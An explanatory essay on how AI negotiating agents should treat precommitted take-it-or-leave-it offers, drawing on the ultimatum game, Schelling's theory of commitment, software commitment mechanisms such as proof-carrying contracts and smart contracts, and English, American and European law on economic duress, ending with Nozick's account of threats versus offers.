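# How AI agents should treat take-it-or-leave-it offers from precommitted counterparts

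## What a precommitted take-it-or-leave-it offer is

In a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the maker will not change the terms, so the other side can only accept or refuse. The maker is precommitted if it has already done something that means it cannot back down, or would be worse off if it did. Güth and Kocher remark in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013) that such offers are probably as old as mankind. More recently, AI agents, which are programs that can act as well as write, have begun to buy, sell and negotiate for people and companies, and a program can commit itself in ways that a human negotiator cannot.

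Suppose two small firms each use an AI agent to order paper. A wholesaler will take $10 off the bill if the firms order together today, and the two agents must agree on how to split the discount in whole dollars. Agent A sends agent B its source code. One line of the code rejects any split that gives A's firm less than $6, and nobody can change that line before the wholesaler's offer expires. B can accept $4 for its firm or forgo the discount.

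The $10 is the surplus, the total gain from reaching a deal. Without a deal, each firm orders alone at the full price and gains nothing, which is the disagreement outcome. Each firm is its agent's principal, the party the agent negotiates for, and each agent is the other's counterpart. The line of code is A's commitment. It is credible if A would actually walk away from an offer of $5, even though $5 would be better for its firm than nothing.

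### The ultimatum game

Economists model this situation as the ultimatum game, which Güth and two students first tested in a study published in 1982. One player, the proposer, divides a sum *p* into a share *x* for itself and a share *y* for the other player, the responder, with *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder sees the division and chooses δ = 1 (accept) or δ = 0 (refuse). The proposer then receives δ*x* and the responder δ*y*, so a refusal leaves both with nothing.

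A responder that waits for the offer and then compares payoffs will accept any positive *y*, because rejecting leaves it with nothing. It accepts $1 just as it accepts $4, and is indifferent only at zero. A proposer that foresees this will offer the smallest positive amount and keep the rest, so in the paper example, A could have written nine into its code instead of six.

The game has other equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans from which neither player gains by departing alone, and Güth and Kocher note that every possible division of the sum is the outcome of one. Suppose B plans to refuse anything under $5, and A offers exactly $5. A gains nothing by offering less, since B would refuse, and B gains nothing by changing its plan. Theorists rule out such equilibria by also requiring subgame perfection, which means that each plan must still be the best one for its owner at every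 point the game could reach, including points the players do not expect to reach. B's plan fails this test because, once A has offered $4, refusing would cost B's firm $4, so the planned refusal is not credible.

The argument assumes that B decides after the offer arrives and considers only money. People often violate the second assumption by rejecting small offers. A responder that could commit to its answer beforehand, and show that it had, would be playing a different game.

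### Giving up the freedom to concede

The rules of the ultimatum game let the proposer make the final offer, but most negotiations have no such rule. A and B can each keep asking for $6 until the discount expires. Every split from $1 to $9 beats no deal for both firms, so both agents know that either would settle for less than it demands. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He wrote that freedom "may be freedom to capitulate", because a negotiator who can still give way will face pressure to do so. He argued that the solution is often to give up some of one's choices voluntarily and irreversibly.

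His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" does little to persuade the seller, who knows it is false. The buyer makes it true by entering an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer only needs to show him the bet to get that price.

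This works only if the commitment is real, which depends partly on the size of the forfeit. With a forfeit of $3,000, the buyer would still gain by paying anything up to $17,000, and an alert seller would hold out for nearly that. Schelling makes the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that a commitment can be seen as a penalty a player attaches to every course of action but one, and that a penalty smaller than the gain from giving in doesn't bind the player. The commitment can also fail if someone else can lift the penalty. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments just move the negotiation to somebody else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede.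 Bets with many people would hold better, since the seller would have to negotiate with all of them.

The other side must also learn of the commitment before making one of its own. If a buyer secretly commits to paying no more than $16,000, he gives up flexibility and gains nothing. If he announces his commitment after the seller is already bound to accept no less than $19,000, he loses the sale. The same happens if each commits before hearing of the other's commitment.

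*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment on whether it matters that a proposer can see the responder's commitment before making an offer. Pairs of participants divided 12 euros; if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder wrote down the smallest share she would accept and the proposer made an offer without seeing it. In another version, the proposer saw the figure first, and the responder could not accept less. If players care only about money, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the ordinary version, but a responder whose minimum is visible should ask for 10 and get it. Actual responders committed to about half the money or slightly more. In the later rounds, nearly every pair with a visible commitment reached a deal, while pairs in the ordinary version kept losing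 money to refusals. The responders did not fully use the theoretical advantage of committing first, but a program written to maximise its principal's payoff might.

### Fixed prices, bluffs, threats and warnings

"Six or no deal" can mean several things, and B would do well to know which of them it is facing.

A shop that sells a ream of paper at $8 to every customer has a fixed price. It may refuse to haggle because haggling takes time, or because other customers would soon expect the same discount, but it could still charge $7 tomorrow. If A writes that six is its limit while its instructions allow it to go down to three, A is bluffing, and a counterpart that holds out will get a better offer. Schelling describes a less clear case, in which a buyer would pay twenty and the seller knows it, but the buyer resolves not to go above sixteen because he is convinced that the seller will yield.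 If the seller yields, it is hard to tell whether the buyer fooled him, because the buyer may not have known what he would do if the seller refused.

A's line of code is a binding commitment, because A has removed its own ability to take less. Schelling uses "threat" to mean a declaration that one will respond to the other side's conduct by doing something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. A would be making a threat if it told B that it would spend $20 of its own firm's money buying up the stock B's firm needs unless B took the $4. A would be giving only a warning if it told B that a third firm had offered A $7 and that A would order from that firm unless B agreed by noon, because doing so would be in A's interest. In Schelling's examples, a landowner makes a threat when he tells a trespasser that he will shoot, and gives a warning when he says that he will call the police.

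These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. A's code hurts A's own firm when it rejects $5, so the refusal looks something like a threat. Whether a proposal counts as a threat in a morally or legally important sense depends on what one compares it with, and theorists disagree about the right comparison.

### How software can commit

In 1956 Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to make commitments like these. Software offers several ways, but B still has something to check with each.

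The most direct way to show a precommitment is to publish the code. Game theorists model this as an open-source game, in which each player submits a program and each program receives the other's source code as an input before play begins. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes a program equilibrium, in which neither side can raise its expected payoff by replacing its program after seeing the other's. The idea dates to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the early constructions were brittle because they relied on exact matching of code. A program that cooperates only with its exact copy won't cooperate with a version that has one renamed variable.

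Reading the code is also not enough, because the other side may be unable to inspect all of it, or its owner may modify it after the inspection (Schlegel and Sun, 2025, *Conditional Recall*). B can see the line with the six in it and still not know whether this is the program that will answer its offer. A partial remedy is remote attestation, in which a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, produces cryptographic proof of which code is running inside it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on these environments, including some that exploit the timing of memory caches. Even a sound attestation only identifies the code. If the code hands the decision to a language model, B knows which model will decide but may still be unable to predict its decision.

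A's firm could instead write "never accept less than $6" into its agent's instructions. This is the weakest of the methods because, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi explain in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), written instructions cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, or something it reads may redirect it. They instead put the check outside the agent. Each action the agent proposes must come with a machine-checkable proof that it keeps to the agreed constraints, and a separate program, the Airlock, runs the action only if the proof is correct. In their example, a travel agency's agent has a budget of 2,000 euros and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission and has no rating yet, no valid proof exists, so the booking does not go through. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that the constraints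 hold for any agent, even a malicious one.

A firm could bind its agent this way to a minimum of $6, and the check would then block an acceptance of $5 whatever B argued. B would still have to trust the proof checker, the software around it and the descriptions of what each action does in the world. It would also have to believe that A's firm has no other way to close the deal, such as having a manager phone B. The construction by Ciliberto and colleagues covers one agent under one contract, so it would not constrain that manager.

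Escrow, in which a third party holds money until some condition is met, is the software version of the bet on the house. A's firm might deposit $7, which the holder gives to charity if A accepts less than $6. This is enough to bind A, because A could gain at most $5 by conceding. In an ordinary negotiation, B does not know what the deal is worth to A, so it cannot tell whether a deposit is large enough to bind A. B must also consider whether the holder would quietly return the money.

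A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold funds, removes the need for a human holder. Its state is public, so B can inspect it at any time. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) models players who deploy such contracts to act for them, and shows that a contract can make a threat credible by committing its owner to act irrationally in certain situations. In a market game in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), a popsicle vendor commits to a strategy that depends on the other parties' commitments, and ends up selling at full price and capturing the buyer's entire gain. But the blockchain records only what happens on it, so B can confirm that the funds are locked but cannot see a side payment in a bank account.

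Finally, A's firm can delegate to a subagent whose only mandate is "six or nothing" and which cannot ask for new instructions before the discount expires. Schelling's human example is a buyer whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which sending a delegate helped the party that sent it, provided the other side could observe the delegate's incentives. The difficulty with software delegates is that they cost almost nothing, so if B refuses, A's firm can immediately start another with a softer mandate.

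Human negotiators often stake their reputation on a demand, but reputation is weaker backing for an AI agent's demand. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that assurances from AI agents can count only as cheap talk, since anyone can start and stop such agents at will and they may have no stable reputation to lose. A shared record of past conduct would help, but only if agents keep a persistent identity; otherwise, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, an agent with a bad record can return under a new one. The same work lists cryptographic certificates that confirm one claim without revealing the details behind it. These could help A show B its minimum of $6 without exposing the rest of its code, which might show how badly its firm wants the discount.

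Most of these tools exist to support promises. Schelling distinguishes a promise, which is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, from a commitment that the other party cannot dissolve. B can release A from a promise to pay B $4 next week, but not from A's commitment to demand $6. Escrow and outside checks support both kinds of commitment equally well, so infrastructure that lets agents rely on one another's promises will also let them make firmer demands.

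### Three questions about one offer

B has now been offered $4. In the simplest case, its choice is between $4 and nothing, so it should accept. Whether the deal should bind B's firm is a legal question. A court may hold the firm to a hard bargain but undo one that the other side obtained by illegitimate pressure. An agent can therefore be right to accept a deal that its principal later has good grounds to contest.

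What policy B should hold towards all such offers is a separate question, because A chose the number six before it wrote to B, based on how it expected B to respond. If B decides to refuse only after A has bound itself, the refusal comes too late to change that number and can only lose both firms the discount. A standing policy that A knew about in advance could have changed it. If A had been sure that B accepts any positive amount, it would have written nine into its code instead of six.

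## How contract law separates hard bargaining from duress

If B accepts the $4, its firm has a contract, and courts will normally hold the firm to it. Neither harsh terms nor the other side's refusal to negotiate is enough to escape a contract. Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a law-school text, reprints the Texas case of *Batsakis v. Demotsis* (1949). In April 1942 a woman in occupied Greece, who could not reach her money in America, borrowed 500,000 drachmas to support her family. By her account they were worth $25. The lender would lend them only if she promised to pay him $2,000 at 8% interest, and she signed. The trial court ordered her to repay $750 plus interest. The appeal court raised this to the full $2,000, because she had received exactly what she bargained for and a poor exchange does not void a contract.

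The judges in that case considered only whether she had received anything of value. A borrower who wanted to escape such a contract today might argue economic duress, the legal ground for undoing a contract that the other side obtained by illegitimate economic pressure.

### What the victim must prove

Lord Burrows sets out the elements of duress in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the leading English decision. The victim must show that the other side applied illegitimate pressure, that the pressure caused the victim to agree, and that the victim had no reasonable alternative.

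The pressure has to be a significant cause of the agreement, but the victim need not have lost the power to choose. Kiener and Patterson (2026) point out in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* that someone who gives in at gunpoint has still weighed the options and made a deliberate choice. They also use two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty to show that the victim's feelings cannot settle whether there was duress. In one, a man tells a struggling nightclub that he will stop coming unless it lets him into its VIP area, and losing him would cost the club $1,000. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner feels the same pressure and gives in both times, but only the threat to spread lies seems to invalidate his consent.

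A contract made under duress is voidable, so the victim can cancel it or keep it. Victims can lose the right to cancel by carrying on as though nothing were wrong. In *Stott v Merit*, an Ontario case from 1988, an employee, fearing for his job, signed an agreement to cover a client's debt after a manager confronted him without warning. The court would have found duress, but the employee's later conduct had confirmed the contract, so he got no remedy.

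B's firm would fail to prove duress, because A did nothing illegitimate by refusing to share a discount on terms it disliked, and B's firm could have ordered its paper alone at the usual price. Both points hold even though A had bound itself in advance.

### The American list of improper threats

American judges often start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Under section 175, a contract is voidable if one party's improper threat induced the other to agree and left it no reasonable alternative. Section 176 lists the improper threats. Some are improper however fair the resulting deal may be:

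- a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as assault or defamation), or a threat that would itself be a crime or tort if it obtained property
- a threat of criminal prosecution
- a bad-faith threat to bring a civil lawsuit
- a threat that breaches the duty of good faith and fair dealing under an existing contract between the parties

Other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is also unfair. These include threats to do something that would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the person making the threat, and threats that are much more effective because of that person's earlier unfair dealing. The category also covers any other use of power for illegitimate ends.

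The rule about harm without benefit comes closest to covering A's line of code, since A's firm gains nothing when its agent turns down $5. But a split of $6 and $4 is hardly unfair. If A had demanded $9, B's firm would have a better argument, though it would still have to show that losing a discount is a harm rather than a missed gain. That depends on the baseline used for comparison, which is a problem for economists and philosophers as much as for lawyers.

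The official comments in Open Casebook judge by practical circumstances whether a party had an adequate alternative to giving in. If a seller refuses to deliver goods it has contracted to supply unless the buyer pays more, a buyer that urgently needs the goods and has looked for substitutes without success can agree to the higher price and cancel the change later. If it could have bought substitutes but never tried, it has to pay the higher price. Going to court is sometimes an adequate alternative. Someone threatened with an ordinary lawsuit can usually defend it, so giving in to the threat is not duress. But if a repairer withholds a machine that its owner urgently needs, suing to get it back may not be adequate, because the owner could suffer heavy losses while waiting.

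### Demanding more in the middle of a contract

In many duress cases, a party that has already promised to do something demands more for doing it. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), a salmon-canning company hired sailors in San Francisco to fish in Alaska. Quimbee's *Alaska Packers’ Association v. Domenico* gives their pay as $50 for the season plus two cents for each salmon they helped catch. Another group signed similar contracts soon after. Once in Alaska, the men stopped work and demanded $100. The place was remote and the season short, so the company could not replace them in time. Its superintendent told them he had no authority to change their contracts, but after a few days he signed new ones at $100.

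When the sailors returned to San Francisco, the company paid only the original wages. They sued and won in the trial court, but the federal appeals court reversed under the doctrine of consideration, which makes a promise binding only if the other side gives something in return. The sailors had offered only the work they already owed, so the promise of higher pay did not bind the company. The superintendent's limited authority, which Schelling recommends as a way to make a refusal credible, did not help him because he would have lost the season's catch by holding out.

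The consideration rule is crude, because it would also defeat a raise that both sides wanted, and because a party can get around it by adding a trivial new duty. Duress lets a court look at the pressure itself, as the New York Court of Appeals did in *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971). In July 1965 the US Navy gave Loral a $6 million contract to build radar sets. The contract set delivery dates, made Loral liable for damages if it was late, and let the Navy cancel if Loral defaulted. Loral ordered 23 of the 40 gear components it needed from Austin, a small company.

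The next year Loral won a second Navy contract and asked for new bids. It offered Austin only the parts on which Austin had bid lowest. Austin then stopped deliveries under the first contract. According to Casebriefs, Austin demanded substantial price increases on the existing order and insisted that Loral buy all 40 components for the second contract from it. Loral asked ten other manufacturers, but none could deliver in time, so it gave in. After the last delivery it sued to get the increase back.

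Loral won by four votes to three and recovered about $22,000. According to LSD.Law's *Austin Instrument, Inc. v. Loral Corp*, the case established New York's modern test, under which a threat to break a contract amounts to duress if the victim cannot get the goods elsewhere and an ordinary lawsuit for breach would not be an adequate remedy. Austin argued that Loral should have tried suppliers outside its approved list, but the majority thought Loral had searched reasonably, given how precisely the parts had to be made. The dissenters thought this was a question of fact that the lower courts had already resolved against Loral.

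Austin could lawfully have refused to bid for anything less than all 40 parts of the second order, or asked for higher prices when it bid for the first. But it could not use deliveries it already owed as leverage. Kiener and Patterson describe the difference as one of timing, since a supplier can set its price before the contract but loses that power once the buyer depends on its promise.

### A monopolist that threatens to stop dealing

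The sailors and Austin both threatened to break a contract. It is harder to decide when a threat is illegitimate if carrying it out would be lawful. English lawyers call duress by such a threat "lawful act duress". The threat in an ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offer is lawful, since anyone who owes the other side nothing is free to walk away.

*CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994) is the standard English example. Gallaher was the only distributor in England of several popular cigarette brands. It delivered an order to the wrong CTN warehouse, and thieves stole the cigarettes before Gallaher could move them. Gallaher thought, wrongly, that CTN had to bear the loss. It demanded the £17,000 price and threatened to withdraw CTN's credit on future orders, which it was entitled to do, if CTN didn't pay. CTN paid, then sued to get the money back and lost.

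Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that the parties were companies dealing at arm's length, and that Gallaher was free to refuse CTN credit for any reason or none. Gallaher's monopoly did not change this, he said, because controlling monopolies was "a matter for Parliament". He gave most weight to Gallaher's honest belief that CTN owed it the money. He did not rule out that a lawful threat between businesses could amount to duress, but he expected such cases to be rare. One of the other judges was uneasy that Gallaher could keep money it had no right to, and wondered whether CTN might recover it on some other ground.

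A New Zealand case, *Dold v Murphy* (2020), is closer to the problem facing B. Three men owned a tourism company, and a buyer offered A$112 million for all of it, far more than they expected. Murphy, who held 6.2% of the shares, refused to sell unless each of the others paid him an extra A$2 million. They paid, and Dold later tried to recover his payment. The court found Murphy's conduct opportunistic but held that he was entitled to act in his own interest. Dold could also have refused to sell. A shareholder who holds out for most of the gain from a deal is thus in much the same legal position as an agent that demands $6 out of $10.

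### The airline and the travel agent

The travel agent in the Times Travel case had much more to lose. Times Travel was a small family business in Birmingham that sold almost nothing except flights to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline with direct flights between the UK and Pakistan. The airline allocated the agency tickets each fortnight, paid commission on its sales, and could end the contract with a month's notice. Even the airline's barrister accepted that the contract was one-sided.

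By 2011 several British agents believed that the airline was underpaying their commission, and some sued. Times Travel stayed out of the lawsuits under pressure from the airline. On 14 September 2012 the airline told all its British agents that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered to reappoint them on new terms. Three days later it cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. The existing contract allowed both steps. One of the agency's two directors had seen a draft of the new contract, but the airline would not let him take a copy away to study and discuss with a lawyer. On 24 September Times Travel signed the new contract, giving up all its claims to unpaid commission under the old one.

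Two years later it sued to cancel the new contract and revive those claims. The largest was for basic commission of 9%, about £1.2 million. It also claimed roughly £250,000 to £300,000 for an additional "overriding" commission and about £57,000 for commission on fuel surcharges.

In the High Court, Mr Justice Warren held that the airline owed the basic and surcharge commissions but not the overriding commission. He accepted that the airline genuinely believed it no longer owed the basic commission, because it had replaced that commission with a different scheme in 2010. He thought the surcharge claim for the period before October 2010 was so strong that Times Travel could have won it without a full trial, but he did not find bad faith even on that claim. However, he found that the airline had designed the notice and the new terms to make agents lose their existing claims. In 2017 he held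 that Times Travel could cancel the contract for duress.

The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2019. Lord Justice David Richards held that a party may use lawful pressure to get something it honestly believes it is entitled to, even without reasonable grounds for that belief. He thought judges could identify bad faith as a fact, whereas a reasonableness standard would leave businesses unsure which of their contracts were safe.

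Times Travel appealed to the UK Supreme Court and lost. Nobody disputed by then that the threat had caused it to sign, or that it had had no reasonable alternative, so the court had to decide only whether the pressure was illegitimate. All five judges agreed that lawful act duress exists in English law and that the airline had not committed it, but they disagreed about why it had not.

### Reprehensible conduct or a bad-faith demand

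Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five judges, began by noting that English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule against exploiting superior bargaining power. A monopolist can refuse to deal or insist on onerous terms. Lawful pressure becomes illegitimate only when it is so reprehensible that enforcing the resulting contract would be unconscionable. He found that English courts had set contracts aside on this ground in only two situations.

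In one of them, a person uses knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes. The bank implied that it might have the son prosecuted, and the father mortgaged his property to cover the debt. The court released the father from the mortgage.

In the other situation, a party that already faces a legal claim uses illegitimate means to put the claimant in a weak position, then makes the claimant give up the claim. *Borrelli v Ting* (2010) concerned James Ting, the former chairman of a collapsed company, who used forgery and false evidence to obstruct a plan to raise money for its liquidation. He dropped his opposition as a court deadline approached, in return for the liquidators' promise not to pursue him. The judges set that promise aside.

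In *The Cenk K* (2012), shipowners agreed to carry a cargo of scrap metal to China, then broke the contract by hiring the ship out to someone else. They assured the customer that they would find another ship and pay full compensation, so the customer did not look for one itself. Once it was too late to find an alternative, the owners made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a substitute ship, on the condition that the customer give up its claims for losses caused by the breach. The customer accepted under protest and later had the waiver set aside.

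The airline had also told Times Travel to take its terms or leave them, and had demanded a waiver. Lord Hodge thought it had only used its power as a monopoly supplier. The trial judge had not found that it used reprehensible means, such as the shipowners' misleading assurances, to make the agency more vulnerable. Lord Hodge added that the airline honestly believed it did not owe the money. So finality alone does not make an offer illegitimate, and it matters more how the party making the offer brought the other side to the point of having to accept.

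Lord Burrows thought "reprehensible" was too vague a guide for business, and proposed a narrower test for demands that the other side give up a legal claim. Such a demand is illegitimate if the party making it has deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and does not genuinely believe it has a defence to the claim, a condition he calls the "bad faith demand" requirement. The airline had increased Times Travel's vulnerability by cutting its ticket allocation, but Times Travel could not prove that the airline knew it was in the wrong. Because Times Travel bore the burden of proof, it also lost on the surcharge commission, where the judge had made no finding of good or bad faith.

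The two tests produce different results if one changes the facts:

| Situation | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist demands a very high price for a new contract | No duress | No duress |
| The airline honestly believes that it owes no commission | No duress | No duress |
| The airline knows that it owes the commission and cuts the tickets to obtain a waiver | No duress without some further reprehensible conduct | Duress |
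| Gallaher knows that CTN does not owe the £17,000 and threatens to withdraw credit | No duress without some further reprehensible conduct | Duress |
| A shipowner breaks a contract, misleads the customer and then demands a waiver | Duress | Duress, if the owner did not believe it had a defence |

Lord Hodge objected that a demand for a waiver is no different in principle from a demand for money as the price of a new contract, which everyone agrees is lawful. Lord Burrows replied that the difference is dishonesty about an existing right. Until two parties have a contract, neither can be dishonest about what the other owes under it, so his test does not affect ordinary bargaining. Lord Hodge also doubted that the test would help many victims, because companies often press claims that their lawyers consider merely arguable, and it is hard to prove that a company knew it had no case. Lord Burrows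 expected judges to be able to decide this, since the more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence they will want before accepting that anyone held it.

If an AI agent made the demand, a court applying his test would also have to decide whose belief counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about mistaken trades between programs that followed fixed rules, and looked at what the programmer had known. That approach is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the developer may never have heard of the debt.

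Lord Hodge's test is the law in England. Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress*, a law firm's briefing, reads the judgment as confining the doctrine to the two situations he identified, although he wrote that its boundaries are not fixed. In *Law Debenture Trust Corporation v Ukraine* (2023), Ukraine argued that Russia had coerced it into issuing $3 billion of bonds. The Supreme Court held that Russia's trade restrictions, and its threats to impose more, could not amount to duress in English law, but that Ukraine's claim that Russia had also threatened to use force needed a trial.

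### Other legal systems

Some courts define duress more narrowly than English courts do. The Court of Appeal of New South Wales held in 2005 that only unlawful conduct, actual or threatened, can be duress, and left victims of lawful pressure to rely on other doctrines, such as unconscionability. Other legal systems let judges examine lawful pressure more closely.

Article 3.2.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, lets a party avoid a contract if an unjustified threat led to it and was so imminent and serious that the party had no reasonable alternative. A threat is unjustified if the threatened act is wrongful in itself, or if it is wrongful to use that act to obtain the contract. The second test can cover threats of lawful acts, but the article does not explain when using such a threat is wrongful.

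Section 123 of the German Civil Code lets a person avoid a contract made under an unlawful threat. German courts may find a threat unlawful because of its means, its end, or the relation between them. A threat of violence is an unlawful means, and a threat that aims at an illegal act has an unlawful end. If both are lawful, judges consider whether it was appropriate to use that means to obtain that end. The owner of stolen goods may threaten to report the thief unless he pays for them, because the report and the payment concern the same wrong. But someone who witnesses a crime may not threaten to report it to collect an unrelated debt from the offender.

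American law is stricter about this threat. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke* (1954), which Kiener and Patterson discuss, the court refused to enforce an agreement that a creditor had obtained by threatening prosecution, and said it would have refused even if the debtor owed the money. German law would give a travel agent more to argue, because a judge could ask whether the airline had a legitimate interest in the waiver and whether restricting the agency's supply of tickets was an appropriate way to get it. The Australian scholars James Edelman and Elise Bant proposed a similar test, which compares the threat with the threatener's legitimate interest in the demand. Lord Burrows rejected it because he thought the results would be too uncertain.

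French law goes furthest in protecting a dependent party. Since 2016, article 1143 of the Civil Code has treated it as duress when one party abuses the other's dependence on it, obtains a commitment the other would not otherwise have made, and gains a manifestly excessive advantage. A business in Times Travel's position might well succeed under this rule, because it depended on the airline for nearly all its income and gave up claims worth more than £1 million to keep its agency. It would not need to prove that the airline had lied or had known that it owed the money. But dependence is not enough without an excessive advantage, so a supplier can still refuse to bargain with a customer that has no alternative.

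### Whether "illegitimate" explains anything

A court that sets aside a contract because the pressure was illegitimate still has to explain what made it illegitimate. Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, notes that American contract law uses "improper" and "bad faith" much as other courts use "illegitimate", and that critics have dismissed these terms as labels that state a conclusion without explaining it. The explanation is hardest to give when the threatened act is lawful, because judges cannot point to a rule it would break. The legal scholar Peter Birks warned in 1989 that judges in such cases would have to rely on social morality.

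Chambers (2021), in *Commercial Negotiations or Illegitimate Pressure?*, complains that Lord Hodge's test refers readers to the "reprehensible characteristics" of the conduct in *Borrelli* and *The Cenk K*, but the paragraph he cites mostly describes what Ting and the shipowners did. Readers have to guess which features mattered. Ting had committed forgery and the shipowners had broken a contract, so earlier unlawful conduct may explain both decisions. Chambers concludes that the courts should abolish lawful act duress, at least the economic kind. Several English scholars had urged the same before the decision. Lord Burrows's best answer to them is that a blackmailer often threatens something he has every right to do, such as telling the truth to a newspaper, and it would be odd if the criminal law could punish him while contract law enforced the deal.

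Shmilovits, in *Shades of legality*, agrees that the Supreme Court's definition is circular but wants to replace it rather than abolish the doctrine. On his definition, pressure is illegitimate when the threat does not match the kind of deal being made. Refusing to sell fits a negotiation over a sale, but threatening to report a customer's son to the police does not. Most take-it-or-leave-it offers would therefore be legitimate, because the only threat is to forgo the deal being offered. Times Travel is harder to classify because the airline had put a new agency contract and a settlement of old debts into one document. A threat to end the agency fits a negotiation over the new contract, but it fits the settlement less well.

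Kiener and Patterson focus on whether the party enforcing the contract has the standing to do so, rather than on the victim's consent. On their view, claiming a contractual right means holding a particular person to account, which requires a kind of authority over that person. A party gains this authority only by treating the other as entitled to make their own decisions. A party that obtains agreement through improper pressure fails to do this and so disqualifies itself from enforcing the contract. They trace this idea to the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf. The victim can cancel the contract or overlook the wrong, which explains why the contract is voidable rather than void. But a victim that had adequate legal remedies and did not use them loses the right to cancel.

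On this account, the conduct that disqualifies a party from enforcing its terms depends on its relationship with the other side. Companies may bargain hard with each other, but they may not cause the other side's distress in order to exploit it. Kiener and Patterson's example is withholding money that one owes in order to force a concession, as a customer did to a nearly ruined contractor in the Alaskan case of *Totem Marine* (1978). Employers have less freedom, and trustees have almost none. Rapid take-it-or-leave-it offers that would be acceptable between companies may disqualify a business from enforcing its terms against a consumer. An AI agent that sells to both would therefore need to know whether each customer is a company or a consumer.

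The theory explains more than the word "illegitimate" does, but it still depends on someone's view of what each relationship permits. Judges who disagree about the norms of commercial bargaining will therefore disagree about who has been disqualified. Kiener and Patterson's own example seems to count against the airline, which withheld commission it owed and then cut off the tickets. Four judges of the UK Supreme Court, however, considered the ticket cut hard-nosed but permissible.

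Kiener and Patterson also challenge the requirement that the victim had no reasonable alternative. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as damaging as missing the deadline, so refusing would be a reasonable alternative. They think the supplier is still coercing the manufacturer, because both options are so bad. But the supplier neither caused the machine's breakdown nor owed anyone the part, and Kiener and Patterson accept elsewhere that a party's dire circumstances are not enough for duress. An English court would probably enforce the price. English judges have been readier to intervene at sea. In 1903 they drastically reduced a tug captain's claim after he had forced an extortionate price on a ship in an emergency. That precedent may rest on special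 rules of maritime salvage, so a buyer on land should not count on it.

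## What makes a threat coercive: baselines, credibility and contrived threats

Whether A has made an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, the state of affairs with which one compares the proposal. If B refuses A's $4, its firm orders paper at the usual price. Compared with that outcome, A has offered B's firm a gain. But if the baseline is the even split of $5 each that B had been counting on, A is threatening to leave B's firm with no gain unless B settles for less.

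In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of how threats differ from offers. On his view, a person makes a threat when he says he will leave someone worse off for refusing than they would be in the normal and expected course of events. He makes an offer when he promises to leave them better off than that in return for something. Nozick used "expected" to cover both what one would predict and what morality requires, which usually agree. For example, a robber's victim could have predicted that strangers would leave him alone, and he also had a right to be left alone.

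In Nozick's slave case, what usually happens differs from what morally ought to happen, so the choice of baseline matters. An owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a particular task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, because the slave can gain a day without a beating. But the owner ought not to beat him at all, and by that standard he is threatening a beating to get the task done. When the two baselines conflict like this, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so the owner has made a threat.

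The same rule can make the predicted course of events the baseline. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for $20 announces that today he will hand them over only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality doesn't require anyone to supply the drugs, but the addict expected to buy them as usual and would prefer to, so the dealer is making a threat. A stranger who proposed the same thing would be making an offer, because the addict had expected nothing from him. By this reasoning, a regular supplier can threaten a customer by replacing its usual terms with a higher price, while a new supplier that asks for the same price is only making an offer.

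But B cannot choose the baseline freely. An even split counts as the baseline only if it would probably have happened, or if A owed it to B. Neither is true of two firms that have never dealt with each other, so on Nozick's account A has made an offer rather than a threat.

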